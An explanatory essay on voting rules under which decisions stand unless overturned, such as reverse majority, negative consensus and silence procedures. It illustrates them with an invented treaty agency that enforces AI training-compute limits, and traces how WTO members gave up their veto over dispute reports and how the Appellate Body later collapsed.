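# Decisions That Stand Unless Overturned: Reverse-Majority and Negative-Consensus Rules, and Their Use in an International AI Agency

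## What does it mean for a decision to stand unless overturned?

In most international organisations, a proposal has no effect until enough member governments vote for it. Under a reversed voting rule, a proposal takes effect unless governments that oppose it gather enough votes to stop it within a set time. Such rules apply to trade disputes, chemical weapons inspections and fines on EU governments, among other things. Their details differ a good deal and are easier to follow with an invented example.

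Suppose a treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model without permission, and sets up an agency to enforce the limit. Like most international organisations, the agency has a secretariat and a political council. The secretariat is the permanent staff, here mostly engineers and inspectors, who work under a director-general. The council has representatives from fifteen member governments, who vote as those governments instruct. The inspectors visit a data centre and conclude that a company there is running a training job at three times the limit. The director-general sends the council a report of this finding, with an order that the host government halt the job.

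Six governments want the order to go ahead. Five oppose it, including the host. The other four depend on the host for trade or security and would rather not take a side, so they abstain or stay away.

Under an ordinary vote, the order to halt training needs eight votes out of fifteen. It gets six, so the training continues, as it would if the council never met. Under a reversed vote, the order takes effect after thirty days unless eight governments vote to reject it. Five do, so on the thirty-first day the host has a legal duty to halt the training. The governments hold the same opinions in both cases. Only the reversion point, the outcome that follows if the council does nothing, has changed, and the four silent governments now help the inspectors instead of the host.

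Reversing the vote makes less difference when every government votes. If all fifteen vote yes or no and eight votes decide, both rules give the same result, because seven or fewer votes against means eight or more in favour. The results can differ when governments abstain or are absent, or when the threshold is above half. If an ordinary vote needs ten of fifteen in favour, six opponents can block the order, but if a reversed vote needs ten of fifteen against, six supporters can uphold it.

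### The four settings

A reversed rule has to specify who issues the decision, how many members are needed to stop it, how long they have to do so, and what applies in the meantime.

The issuer in the example is the director-general. Elsewhere it may be a panel of independent experts, the European Commission (the EU's executive), or a single government. For example, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, and the director-general starts preparing once the request meets the formal requirements. The issuer's power also depends on whether the council can rewrite the text or only accept or reject it.

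The override threshold is the number of members needed to stop the decision, and its effect depends greatly on whom the treaty counts. The Convention's Executive Council, its political council, can call off a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part. On the invented council, three-quarters means twelve votes, and if both parties sat on the council, the twelve would have to come from the remaining thirteen members. When the threshold is a share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote to let the decision stand. Most decisions on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, need only a majority of those present and voting, with two-thirds of the members as a quorum. If the invented treaty had used that formula,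 the ordinary vote would have passed by six to five, and the host would have lost under either rule.

The objection window is the time allowed for overturning a decision. For a challenge inspection, it is 12 hours after the Executive Council receives the request. For the EU fine described below, it is 10 days, and for trade rulings it is 30 or 60 days, depending on whether they come from an appeal. A short window favours the issuer because ambassadors need instructions from home, and a dozen governments rarely decide overnight. A longer one gives opponents time to organise and pressure undecided governments.

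The last setting is whether a decision takes effect while it can still be overturned. A challenge inspection goes ahead while the Executive Council deliberates, because the Convention does not allow the deliberations to delay it. In a trade dispute, the losing government has to announce how it will comply only after the ruling has been adopted. Either approach could cause problems for the invented agency. If the training job needs three more weeks and the window is thirty days, an order that takes effect only when the window closes would come after the model is finished. If the order binds at once, it could cost the company a great deal of money over a finding that the council then overturns.

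### Positive consensus, negative consensus and reverse majority

Many international bodies decide by positive consensus. The *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty text on disputes between members, contains a standard definition: a body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects to the proposed decision. Members do not have to express support, but a single formal objection stops the decision. A member cannot block it by staying away or by complaining without formally objecting. InforMEA's *Formal objection* entry defines a formal objection as a spoken or written statement informing the meeting that the delegation objects to adoption.

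Negative consensus, also called reverse consensus, applies this definition of consensus to rejection. A decision takes effect unless the members reject it by consensus. Under the WTO text, the members adopt a panel's report on a trade dispute unless they decide "by consensus not to adopt" it or one of the parties appeals. Any member present can therefore block a rejection by objecting to it. The government that won the case can do this, so the members can reject the report only if the winner does not object.

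With a reverse majority, a decision takes effect unless a majority, often a qualified one, votes to reject it. Under the European Union's *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, a chapter of its law on government deficits, the Commission recommends a fine of 0.2% of a country's GDP if its government has not taken effective action to correct an excessive deficit. The fine counts as adopted by the Council, where the member governments vote, unless the Council rejects it by a qualified majority within 10 days of the recommendation. The Council can also amend the recommendation by a qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page explains that this normally means at least 55% of member states, or 15 of 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a fine therefore takes roughly the same coalition as passing an EU law.

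All of these rules can be ranked by how many members it takes to stop a decision. In a council of fifteen with everyone present, it takes one member under positive consensus and all fifteen under negative consensus. Under a reverse majority, it takes eight, ten or twelve, depending on whether the treaty requires a simple majority, two-thirds or three-quarters.

### Silence procedures, opt-outs and vetoes

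Under a silence procedure, as under a reversed vote, a text takes effect if nobody reacts, but under a silence procedure a single objection blocks it. The UN General Assembly introduced one in March 2020 through its *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020), when the pandemic made meetings in New York impractical. Under the Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), its president sent the draft to all member states with a deadline at least 72 hours away. If no objection arrived, the president sent a second letter confirming adoption. As Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020) noted, one email from an objecting government was enough to stop the adoption. The president then told members that the silence was broken, and could send the draft back to its sponsors for more talks. A revised text could go through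 another round, but there was no provision for a vote to overcome the objection.

A silence procedure is thus positive consensus by correspondence. When one or more allies break silence at NATO, the proposal normally goes back for further work, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies (2003), and NATO usually does not disclose which ally objected. An expert commission of the International Seabed Authority (2023), which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, adopted 22 draft reports and recommendations by silence between 2020 and 2022. It also has a rule of procedure that defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. Silence procedures are convenient for passing texts that nobody strongly opposes, but one would be useless against the host government in the invented example, which would immediately email an objection.

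An opt-out is a state's right to exempt itself from a decision that still binds the others. This can work for a general standard, such as one on how companies must report large training jobs, because the standard is still useful with thirteen or fourteen participants. It makes no sense for an order directed at one country, because the only government that has to act on the order is the one that would opt out.

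A veto is a single member's power to stop a decision for everyone. Positive consensus gives every member a veto, and silence procedures preserve it. *To Protect the Pledge*, an essay on NATO's decision-making, describes each ally as holding a veto even though the alliance proceeds without asking anyone for an affirmative vote. Reversed voting removes this veto, but a treaty could restore it for selected members, for example by providing that the order stands unless eight governments reject it or one of the two largest objects. Either of those two governments could then block the order alone, as it could under positive consensus.

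The table applies each rule to the invented order, with the same six governments in favour, five against and four silent.

| Rule | What stops the order | Nobody reacts | Six for, five against, four silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority of all members | Fewer than eight votes in favour | No effect | No effect |
| Positive consensus | One formal objection at the meeting | Takes effect, if the chair puts it to a meeting | No effect |
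| Silence procedure | One objection before the deadline | Takes effect | No effect |
| Opt-out | Nothing; objectors are exempt | Binds all fifteen | Binds ten, but not the host |
| Reverse majority | Eight votes to reject | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| Negative consensus | Agreement of all to reject | Takes effect | Takes effect |

### Finding, breach and sanction

The director-general's report in the example contains several decisions, and a treaty can attach a different voting rule to each.

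The finding that the training job used three times the permitted computing power is a finding of fact. Engineers can check it against electricity records and chip logs. They can be wrong, but a vote would not change whether the finding is true. A finding of breach applies the treaty's rules to the facts. The company may have held a valid permit, or the treaty may bind only governments, in which case somebody has to judge whether the host supervised the company properly. A finding of breach is usually followed by an order to put things right, like the order to halt the job. A sanction comes after that and imposes a penalty, such as a halt to chip deliveries or the loss of voting rights.

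The Chemical Weapons Convention separates these steps. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors' final report contains their factual findings and an assessment of how far the inspected state cooperated. The director-general sends the report to all member states without a vote. The Executive Council then considers whether any non-compliance has occurred and takes measures if it thinks further action is necessary. The Convention's reversed vote applies only to whether the inspection takes place. Under the European Union provision, the reversed vote applies to the fine, after the EU Council has decided that the government failed to act. WTO panels set out the facts, the applicable rules and their reasoning in one report, and a reversed vote applies to the whole report.

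The IAEA separates finding facts from finding a breach less clearly. Under its Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. But the state has to remedy only the non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", and the Board makes that finding by an ordinary vote. The staff may not take instructions from any government, but the Director General works under the Board's authority, so the secretariat makes its judgments independently but does not have the final say on their consequences.

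The Board does use this discretion. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counts six countries that the Board has reported for non-compliance. In two others, South Korea and Egypt, the Board considered the breaches very serious but made no formal finding. Carlson attributes the failures in those two countries to poor training, weak regulators and similar faults, which suggests that the Board had grounds for leniency. The same facts can support different conclusions about breach, and facts are often incomplete. The Board may also find non-compliance when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material went to weapons, so it does not need proof of a bomb programme. Carlson takes the usual standard to be the balance of probabilities. A rule that let the inspectors' view of breach stand by default would move the judgment about whether a country is in breach, and not just the measurements, from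 the Board to the staff.

### Why states adopt such rules, and what they fear

Governments usually adopt these rules because ordinary procedures get stuck. The WTO still normally decides by positive consensus, and Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* recounts how a few members blocked a request by 66 others in February 2025 to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the organisation's treaties. In a dispute, the blocking member may be the accused, and even one that expects to lose can gain months by asking for more discussion. But governments also fear that under these rules officials will end up deciding matters on which ministers used to have the last word. Seikel (2016) argues that the EU's apparently technical change to its deficit rules shifted power from member states towards the Commission.

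## How much power does a reversed vote give to whoever drafts the finding?

Whether ministers should worry about this depends on how much officials can get past a council that votes only on what the officials have written. The standard way to work this out comes from research on American school budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes towns where an official such as a school superintendent, called the agenda setter, draws up the budget and residents vote yes or no. Nobody else can put a budget to the vote. If the residents vote no, spending reverts to a level that the law has set in advance, such as zero or last year's figure, which the setter cannot change. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what every resident wants.

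If anyone could propose a budget, the median voter's favourite would win, because it beats every other budget in a straight vote. But when only one proposal is on the ballot, voters can compare it only with the fallback. The proposer can therefore ask for the largest budget that half of them still prefer to the fallback, and the worse the fallback is, the more the proposer can ask for. In Oregon, school boards could spend a certain amount without a vote, under a formula based on each district's spending in 1916. In many districts that amount was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that those districts would spend more than similar ones with an adequate fallback, although they had not yet tested this. They also warned about a bill then before Congress that would have made agencies justify their budgets from zero every five years. If legislators were unwilling to let a programme close, the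 threat of a zero budget would help the agency.

Under a reversed vote, a rejection still leaves the status quo in place, as it does in the referendum. But if the council does nothing, the staff's own proposal takes effect, so the staff set the reversion point, which the superintendent could not change.

### Fifteen governments on a scale

Suppose fifteen governments have to decide how strict a new rule should be. Government 1 wants a strictness of 1, government 2 wants 2, and so on up to 15. There is no rule now, so the status quo is 0. The staff want 20. Each government prefers whichever outcome is nearer to the strictness it wants and, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, accepts the proposal if it is indifferent.

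Each government will then accept anything up to twice its ideal point. Government 6, for example, is six steps from both no rule and 12, so it would accept 11 but reject 13. The strictest result the staff can obtain is therefore twice the number of the government whose vote decides the matter. If ten governments must approve, the staff need the ten strictest, 6 to 15. Government 6 is the most reluctant of these, so the staff can get 12. If ten must reject, the staff's proposal stands unless the ten most lenient governments, 1 to 10, all vote against it. Government 10 would be the last to join them, and it accepts anything up to 20, so the staff can get 20.

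| Rule | Deciding government | Strictest result the staff can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive consensus | 1 | 2 |
| Ten must approve | 6 | 12 |
| Eight must approve | 8 | 16 |
| Eight must reject | 8 | 16 |
| Ten must reject | 10 | 20 |
| Twelve must reject | 12 | 20 (anything up to 24 would stand) |
| All must reject | 15 | 20 (anything up to 30 would stand) |
| Any one can reject | 1 | 2 |

If every member votes for or against, reversing the vote matters only when the threshold is a supermajority. Suppose there are fifteen members and a rule needs ten votes in favour, which protects its opponents. If the rule instead stands unless ten members vote against it, six supporters are enough to keep it, so the threshold now protects them to the same degree. The EU made a switch of this kind for its budget fines, and Seng and Biesenbender (2012) expected it to give the Commission substantially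 more power over governments that break the rules.

Under a silence procedure (the last row of the table), the staff get only 2, the same as under positive consensus, so wording that makes decisions "stand by default" gains them nothing in that case.

At the other extreme, the results can look hard to defend. If rejection takes twelve votes, a strictness of 20 stands even though nine of the fifteen governments vote against it and would rather have no rule at all. The eight-vote result is also odd, because all fifteen governments would prefer 15 to 16, but only the staff can make a proposal and they have no reason to propose 15. Romer and Rosenthal found the same thing in an example where a highway department wants to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win a vote for a new one even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

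A tolerable status quo limits the staff a good deal. Suppose a rule of 8 is already in force. With an override threshold of eight, the staff cannot get a stricter rule, because governments 1 to 8 would all vote it down. With a threshold of twelve, the staff can still raise the rule to 16, because only eleven governments would oppose it.

### Governments that do not vote

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that everyone votes, and left the question of turnout for later work. Turnout matters a great deal in an international council, because governments often have reasons to stay out of a dispute.

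Both rules gave 16 with everyone present, but they give different results if governments 7, 8 and 9 stay away and the thresholds still count all fifteen members. If eight must approve, the staff need governments 5 and 6 as well as the six strictest, so they can get no more than 10. If eight must reject, only the six most lenient governments are certain to vote no, so the staff get their full 20. Abstaining would have the same effect as staying away.

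The EU long used both rules side by side. Committees of national representatives oversee the Commission when it writes the detailed measures that implement EU laws, a system called comitology. *Delegation, Comitology, and the Separation of Powers in the European Union* (Ballmann, Epstein and O'Halloran, 2002) describes the procedures when the EU had fifteen members. Those members had 87 votes between them, and a qualified majority required 62. In a "management" committee, the Commission could adopt its measure unless 62 votes went against it. In a "regulatory" committee, it needed 62 votes in favour, and otherwise had to take the measure to the Council. If governments with 40 votes supported a measure, governments with 20 opposed it and the rest abstained, the Commission could adopt it under the management procedure but would have to take it to the Council under the regulatory one.

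Ballmann and colleagues then built a formal model of these committees, in which the Commission wants more common European regulation than most governments do. The Commission never does worse with a management committee than with a regulatory one, and sometimes does better. This is because, as in the table, the deciding vote belongs to a government closer to the Commission's view when opponents have to assemble the qualified majority.

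### When the council can rewrite the text

So far the council could only accept or reject the proposal. Some councils can also change it, as the EU Council can with a recommended fine. Tsebelis and Garrett analyse what happens when the Commission decides how to apply a law and the Council can respond by passing a new one, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*. They place seven governments on a line from 1 (least in favour of European integration) to 7 (most in favour), and assume the Commission favours integration more than any of them.

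If the Council can change the law only by unanimity, the Commission can choose anything between 1 and 7, because any change would leave at least one government worse off. It will choose something very close to 7. If five of the seven governments can change the law, only outcomes between 3 and 5 are safe from being overturned, so the Commission chooses 5. If a simple majority can change it, the result is 4, the median government's ideal, and the Commission has no discretion.

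By the same reasoning, the staff in the fifteen-government example get roughly half as much when the council can replace their text as when it can only reject it. If eight governments can replace the text, the outcome is 8 instead of 16. If replacement takes ten governments, the staff can get 10, because only nine want something more lenient. If it takes twelve, the staff can get 12. With ten or twelve votes required, they get 20 when the council can only reject.

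Tsebelis and Garrett assume that the Council can easily monitor the Commission and pass new laws, which is a strong assumption for decisions with a short objection window. Opponents of a challenge inspection have 12 hours. They might agree in that time that they dislike the plan, but they would struggle to draft an alternative and find ten governments to vote for it. A right to amend is much more useful if the treaty allows weeks to use it.

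### Adding another layer of oversight

Having a committee check the staff's proposals before the council sees them may not reduce the staff's power. Ballmann and colleagues find that in the EU, an additional committee either makes no difference or helps the Commission. *Policymaking, comitology, and the balance of power in the European Union* (Steunenberg, Koboldt and Schmidtchen, 1996) had already used game theory to study the EU's committee procedures. It assumes that the Council always reaches the same result once a dispute gets there, whereas Ballmann and colleagues let that result depend on what the Commission proposed.

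In this model, a proposal reaches the Council only if the committee refers it there, so the Commission has to satisfy the committee and not the Council. The committee compares the proposal with what it expects the Council to do instead. A committee whose views are close to the Commission's lets through measures that the Council would have rejected or rewritten. The paper's example is from 1996, after China had licensed more textile exports to the EU than a trade agreement allowed. The Commission proposed to admit the surplus and deduct it from the next year's quota. The committee agreed, although Portugal voted against. Portugal challenged the decision in the European Court of Justice, which annulled it because the Commission had exceeded its powers.

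Giving the Council a veto can also strengthen the Commission. Without a veto, the Council has to agree on a replacement if it dislikes the Commission's text. A veto gives the governments most hostile to EU regulation a chance to reject the text outright, so a referral is likely to end further from what the committee wants. The committee then becomes more reluctant to refer proposals, and the Commission can propose more of what it wants. This happens only if the Council would use the veto and the committee was already wavering between accepting the proposal and referring it. A 1999 reform that made the veto harder to use, apparently for the Commission's benefit, could therefore have hurt the Commission in some cases.

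All of this assumes that the committee and the Council want different things, which is not obvious when the same governments appoint both. But they can differ. Ballmann and colleagues mention an Austrian coalition, divided over nuclear power, that sent only opponents of it to the relevant committee.

### Findings that do not lie on a scale

These models fit findings of fact poorly. In the invented data centre inspection, the inspectors find that a company used three times the permitted computing power. Even if they want the agency to be stricter, they cannot report six times the limit without falsifying the result. A government that votes to reject the finding is not choosing a more moderate number either. The inspectors therefore have nothing to bargain with, and the override threshold determines only how many governments it takes to suppress the measurement.

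The evidence may be less clear, however. If the electricity records are consistent with anything from just under the limit to three times it, the staff have to decide which figure to report, and that is partly a decision about how strict to be. They also choose which sites to examine first and when to report. In cases like these, the drafter of a finding has some of the superintendent's power, and governments may find that power harder to see.

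Scholars disagree about how much harder. Tsebelis and Garrett discuss Burley and Mattli's argument that the Commission and the EU's court can shield their choices from retaliation by presenting them as impartial and technical. Tsebelis and Garrett find this implausible, because governments would have to miss something that academics see easily. Their reply is more convincing for a large government with its own engineers than for a small one that depends on the agency for information.

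An order to put things right raises a different difficulty, because it usually involves several choices at once. It may specify how much a company has to change, who pays and by when, and a government can be strict about one of these and lenient about another. Tsebelis and Garrett point out that once there are two dimensions, there is almost never a median government whose preferred outcome beats all the others. A council that can amend may then find a majority for one text, a different majority for a second text that beats it, and so on. The result can depend on the order in which the chair puts the options to a vote. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda appears to be enough, in some circumstances, to control what a group decides, although the limits of those circumstances were not yet known. Stone Sweet and Sandholtz, in *A Comment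 on Tsebelis and Garrett*, complain more generally that the supposedly unified model of EU politics is "something much more limited". That seems a fair warning against reading the numbers above as forecasts. They show which way a rule pushes the outcome and which government it makes decisive.

### Restraint, budgets and appointments

The superintendent in the model cares only about the next vote. An agency's staff work with the same governments for years, and a government that loses badly may remember it. Tsebelis and Garrett assume that the Commission and the court want to avoid being overruled because it would damage their reputation for impartiality. The staff may therefore propose less than they could get, as the Commission has done with budget fines.

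The staff also have a more immediate reason to be cautious, because they do not know exactly where each government stands. If eight votes are enough to reject, a proposal of 16 has seven against it, and misjudging a single government can get it rejected and leave the staff with 0. If rejection takes twelve votes, a proposal of 20 has nine against it, and the staff can be wrong about two more governments without having it rejected. A high override threshold therefore encourages bolder proposals even from staff who would never knowingly provoke a rejection.

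The number of times a council overturns staff proposals is poor evidence of who holds power, because the staff adjust their proposals in advance. In the model by Ballmann and colleagues, the committee never refers anything to the Council, because the Commission always proposes something the committee will accept. They cite a Commission report from 1989 that put actual referrals at 2% of cases. That figure would be expected whether the committees were very influential or did nothing. In interviews, most Commission officials said the committees had a considerable effect, but the interviewers spoke to few people and some answers were contradictory. Christiansen and Lange, in *Bureaucratic Collusion*, describe the scrutiny of the Commission's delegated powers as limited.

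Governments have other ways to control staff besides voting on their proposals. They can write a narrow mandate at the start, although Tsebelis and Garrett note that this also takes votes, and is harder to agree on by unanimity than by majority. They can also cut the budget or choose who writes the proposals. If eight of the fifteen governments can appoint the director-general, they could pick someone whose ideal point is 8. That person would propose 8 under every rule in the table except the two that let a single government object, so the voting rule would hardly matter.

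In practice, this kind of control is looser, because appointments come years before most of the disputes, and a director-general with a fixed term can disappoint the governments that chose them. EU commissioners and judges served renewable fixed terms when Tsebelis and Garrett wrote, but the risk of not being reappointed did not seem to restrain them much.

The rule for appointments may also differ from the rule for findings. If the treaty requires positive consensus to fill a post or approve a budget, a government that cannot block a report can still block the appointment or salary of the person who would write it. At the WTO, the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body until too few members were left to hear a case.

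## Why did WTO members give up their veto over dispute reports?

The WTO has an appeals body because in 1994 its members gave up the power to block rulings against them in trade disputes. Governments had that power under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, which dated from 1948. When one government accused another of breaking the GATT, a panel of experts heard the case and wrote a report. The report had no legal force until the member governments adopted it by positive consensus, which meant that any member, including the loser, could block it by objecting.

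Many losing governments still let reports through, since they would want other governments to do the same in the next case. But Van den Bossche (2021), in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, writes that from the early 1980s more and more reports never became binding because the loser refused to join the consensus. The veto probably also affected the reports that did become binding, because a panel that wanted its report adopted had to write one that the loser could accept.

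If the losing government blocked a report, the winner had no legal remedy left. The United States increasingly acted on its own, using Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose trade sanctions without international permission on countries whose policies it considers discriminatory or harmful to American companies. Van den Bossche describes the new dispute system, which governments negotiated between 1986 and 1993, as a response to this unilateralism. The other governments wanted retaliation to require international permission, and in return the United States would get rulings that the loser could not block.

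Giving up the veto left governments exposed to bad rulings. Under the GATT, a government that thought a panel had misread the treaty could block the report. Because reports would now take effect automatically, members wanted a second hearing as a safeguard. They created the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, whereas panels usually have three, chosen for a single case.

### The four automatic decisions

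The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member government sits, makes most formal decisions under the WTO text on disputes. It normally decides by positive consensus, but the text requires negative consensus at four points.

| Decision | When it takes effect | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel (Article 6.1) | At the latest, at the meeting after the one where the request first appears on the agenda | Consensus not to set it up |
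| Adopting a panel report (Article 16.4) | Within 60 days of circulation to members | Consensus not to adopt, or an appeal by a party |
| Adopting an appeal report (Article 17.14) | Within 30 days of circulation | Consensus not to adopt |
| Authorising retaliation (Article 22.6) | Within 30 days of the end of the period for complying | Consensus to reject the request |

A case starts with consultations between the two governments. If these don't settle it within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel. The accused government can refuse once. On 24 November 2026, Brazil made its first request for a panel on duties of 25% and 12.5% that the United States had imposed on its exports after two Section 301 investigations. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the United States said it could not agree, which blocked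 the request. The Brazilian magazine Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026) points out that the United States cannot block a second request alone. Brazil could renew its request on 17 December, so the objection gained the United States about three weeks.

The accused could also stall by refusing to agree on who sits on the panel. To prevent this, the treaty lets either party ask the WTO's director-general to appoint the panellists if they have not agreed within 20 days.

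The panel then has six months to report to the parties, and at most nine months from its establishment to circulate the report. Members get at least 20 days to read the report before the Dispute Settlement Body considers it, and those with objections must submit written reasons ten days before the meeting. The objections are recorded but do not stop adoption. If a party appeals, the Appellate Body can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions, and the parties must accept the Appellate Body's report unconditionally once it is adopted.

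A government that has lost gets a "reasonable period" to change its law or policy. If the parties cannot agree on its length, an arbitrator sets it, under a guideline that it should not exceed 15 months from adoption of the report. If the loser still has not complied and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation has to match the harm done. The loser can take a dispute over the amount to arbitration, but it cannot veto the retaliation itself. Even with automatic adoption and everyone keeping to the schedule, an appealed case can take about 12 months from the creation of the panel to adoption and another 15 before retaliation starts.

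The fourth decision has a drafting problem. The winner has a right to automatic authorisation to retaliate within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period, but if the loser claims to have complied, a panel needs up to 90 days to check. Waiting for the panel may make the winner miss the deadline, but otherwise it has to request retaliation before anyone has established that the loser is still in breach. Van den Bossche lists this among the system's early crises, dating it to 1999. Governments get around the problem by agreeing privately on the order of the steps. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that the EU and Indonesia notified such an agreement that month, after Indonesia had already requested countermeasures.

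### Has anyone ever managed to reject a report?

There is no known case of members rejecting a report by consensus. Van den Bossche counts 235 panel reports and 148 Appellate Body reports adopted by October 2021.

The winner can always prevent a report's rejection by objecting, but sometimes even the winner does not want the report adopted. The panel may have accepted one of its claims on grounds that will hurt it in a later case, or the two sides may have settled. Even then, any other member present can prevent rejection by objecting, and a member with a similar complaint against the loser may want the ruling adopted.

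An easier way for both parties to avoid a ruling is to ask for more time. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026, so the 60 days ran out in late September. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked for postponements while they seek a settlement, most recently until 17 December, and the other members have agreed. The automatic rule therefore removes the loser's veto but leaves the two parties a good deal of control when they act together.

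The negative-consensus rule worked well as a way of producing binding rulings for more than two decades. Van den Bossche notes that the International Court of Justice delivered 77 judgments between 1995 and October 2021, while governments brought 606 disputes to the WTO. He also says that governments which had to withdraw or amend an illegal measure did so in more than 80% of cases. He is not a neutral source, since he sat on the Appellate Body from 2009 to 2019 and chaired it. A government can also amend a measure without satisfying the complainant, and some governments never comply. The agenda for October 2026 included updates on eight rulings that the losing governments had still not implemented, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

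### What stayed under positive consensus

The negotiators reversed the vote for rulings but not for two other decisions that turned out to matter as much.

The first was correcting a ruling. The Appellate Body sometimes had to decide what a vague treaty phrase meant, and governments might think it got the answer wrong. A national parliament that disagrees with a court's reading of a law can change the law. WTO members can amend their treaties or adopt their own interpretation, and the WTO's dispute rules expressly preserve the right to seek one. But in practice members make these decisions by consensus, so any government that likes the ruling can block the correction. Van den Bossche, who thinks the Appellate Body mostly did its job properly, counts this among the main causes of its collapse. He adds that because members could not negotiate new rules, they tried to get them through litigation,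 which gave the Appellate Body more vague phrases to interpret.

The second was appointing the judges. Appellate Body judges serve four years and can be reappointed once. The treaty says that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but the Dispute Settlement Body fills them by positive consensus. If WTO members cannot agree, the seat stays empty, because the director-general has no power to fill it after 20 days, as there is with a panel. Three judges have to hear each appeal, so a government that keeps five of the seven seats empty can stop all appeals.

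The United States refused to let the selection of new Appellate Body members begin, and by 11 December 2019 only one member was left. Thirteen appeals were pending then. The Appellate Body finished three of them, and the other ten remained undecided. The last member's term ended on 30 November 2020.

Earlier American administrations had used the same power on a smaller scale. Van den Bossche accuses the United States of acting both openly and secretly against the independence of Appellate Body members, mainly when they came up for reappointment.

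### The American complaints

The US Trade Representative's office, which negotiates trade agreements for the American government, published its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) two months after the Appellate Body lost its quorum. The report makes two kinds of complaint.

Some complaints are about how the tribunal behaved. It missed its deadlines and let members whose terms had ended finish their cases. It reviewed panels' findings of fact, including findings about what a country's own law means, although the treaty limits appeals to questions of law. It gave opinions on issues that didn't have to be decided to resolve the dispute, and told panels to treat its earlier rulings as binding precedent.

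The other complaints are about what the Appellate Body decided, and most concern the tariffs that importing countries use to protect their industries. One is about "zeroing". To work out whether a foreign company was dumping, or selling abroad below its home price, American officials compared prices across many sales. When the export price was higher than the home price, they counted the difference as zero instead of letting it offset sales below the home price, so they found more dumping. The Appellate Body prohibited this, although USTR argues that nothing in the treaty does. Another complaint is about whether a Chinese state-owned company counts as a "public body", which would make its cheap loans or steel a subsidy that other countries can counteract. USTR thinks any government-controlled company should count, but the Appellate Body applied a narrower test.

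USTR also objects on constitutional grounds. The introduction to its report denies the legitimacy of "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the agreement of the United States or approval by Congress. This objection would apply to almost any international court whose judgments bind without further consent, and the United States had agreed to this one. The narrower claim is that the United States agreed to a tribunal that would apply the treaties as written, and that the tribunal did not do so. The treaty does say that rulings cannot add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. But there is no neutral way to decide whether a ruling has done this, because the tribunal accused of misreading the treaty also has the last word on what it means.

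The EU, China, India and Canada reject the charge of systematic overreach, but many members thought some of the procedural complaints had merit or were at least worth addressing. In November 2018, the EU, China, India and nine others proposed amendments, which the United States turned down within three weeks. New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, then led talks in 2019 that produced a draft decision. Van den Bossche calls it a careful compromise that dealt with American concerns and kept the core of the appeal system. The United States, which had taken little part in the talks and made no proposals of its own, rejected the draft as insufficient in October 2019.

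### Does a late report lose its automatic effect?

One procedural complaint bears directly on the reversed vote. Article 17.5 says that an appeal should normally take 60 days and may "in no case" exceed 90. USTR accepts that the Appellate Body generally met this deadline before 2011. Afterwards it often did not, and it stopped asking the parties to consent to the delay. According to Van den Bossche, disputes were growing larger and more complicated in the same period while money and other resources fell short, which may explain some of the delay.

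American delegates in Geneva argued that a report issued after 90 days is not an Appellate Body report of the kind Article 17.14 describes, so it does not qualify for negative consensus. On this reading, it would need positive consensus like any other decision, and the losing party could block it, as it could under the GATT.

The argument has some basis in the text. The deadline is mandatory, and automatic adoption is an exception to the normal rule, so the exception arguably covers only reports made according to the rules. But Article 17.14 does not mention the 90 days, and Article 17.5 does not say what happens if the Appellate Body misses them. The practical effects would also be odd. The winner would lose its ruling because of a delay it did not cause. Losers would regain their veto mostly in the largest disputes, which take the longest, and they could help cause the delay by appealing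 on many points, since the Appellate Body must address every issue a party properly raises.

The drafters could have avoided the argument by adding one sentence, for example one saying that a late report still stands, or that the panel's report takes effect if the appeal is not finished in time. The second rule would have had a large effect after 2019.

### Appeals into the void

The loss of the Appellate Body took away the second hearing and also gave losing governments back the veto they had under the GATT, although the rules on adoption have not changed. Under Article 16.4, members cannot consider a panel report for adoption while an appeal is pending. Because the Appellate Body has no judges, an appeal now stays pending indefinitely. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal, and the report never reaches the meeting where it would have been adopted automatically. People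 in Geneva call this appealing "into the void".

Between December 2019 and October 2021, members adopted only one panel report, and losing governments appealed all the others. By September 2026, there had been 25 appeals "into the void", that is, to an Appellate Body with no members. Four of them came in the past year, according to the head of the WTO's legal affairs division (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States, one of the appellants, blocked for the 95th time a proposal to fill the vacancies on 24 February 2026, and then appealed a panel ruling against its own tax credits.

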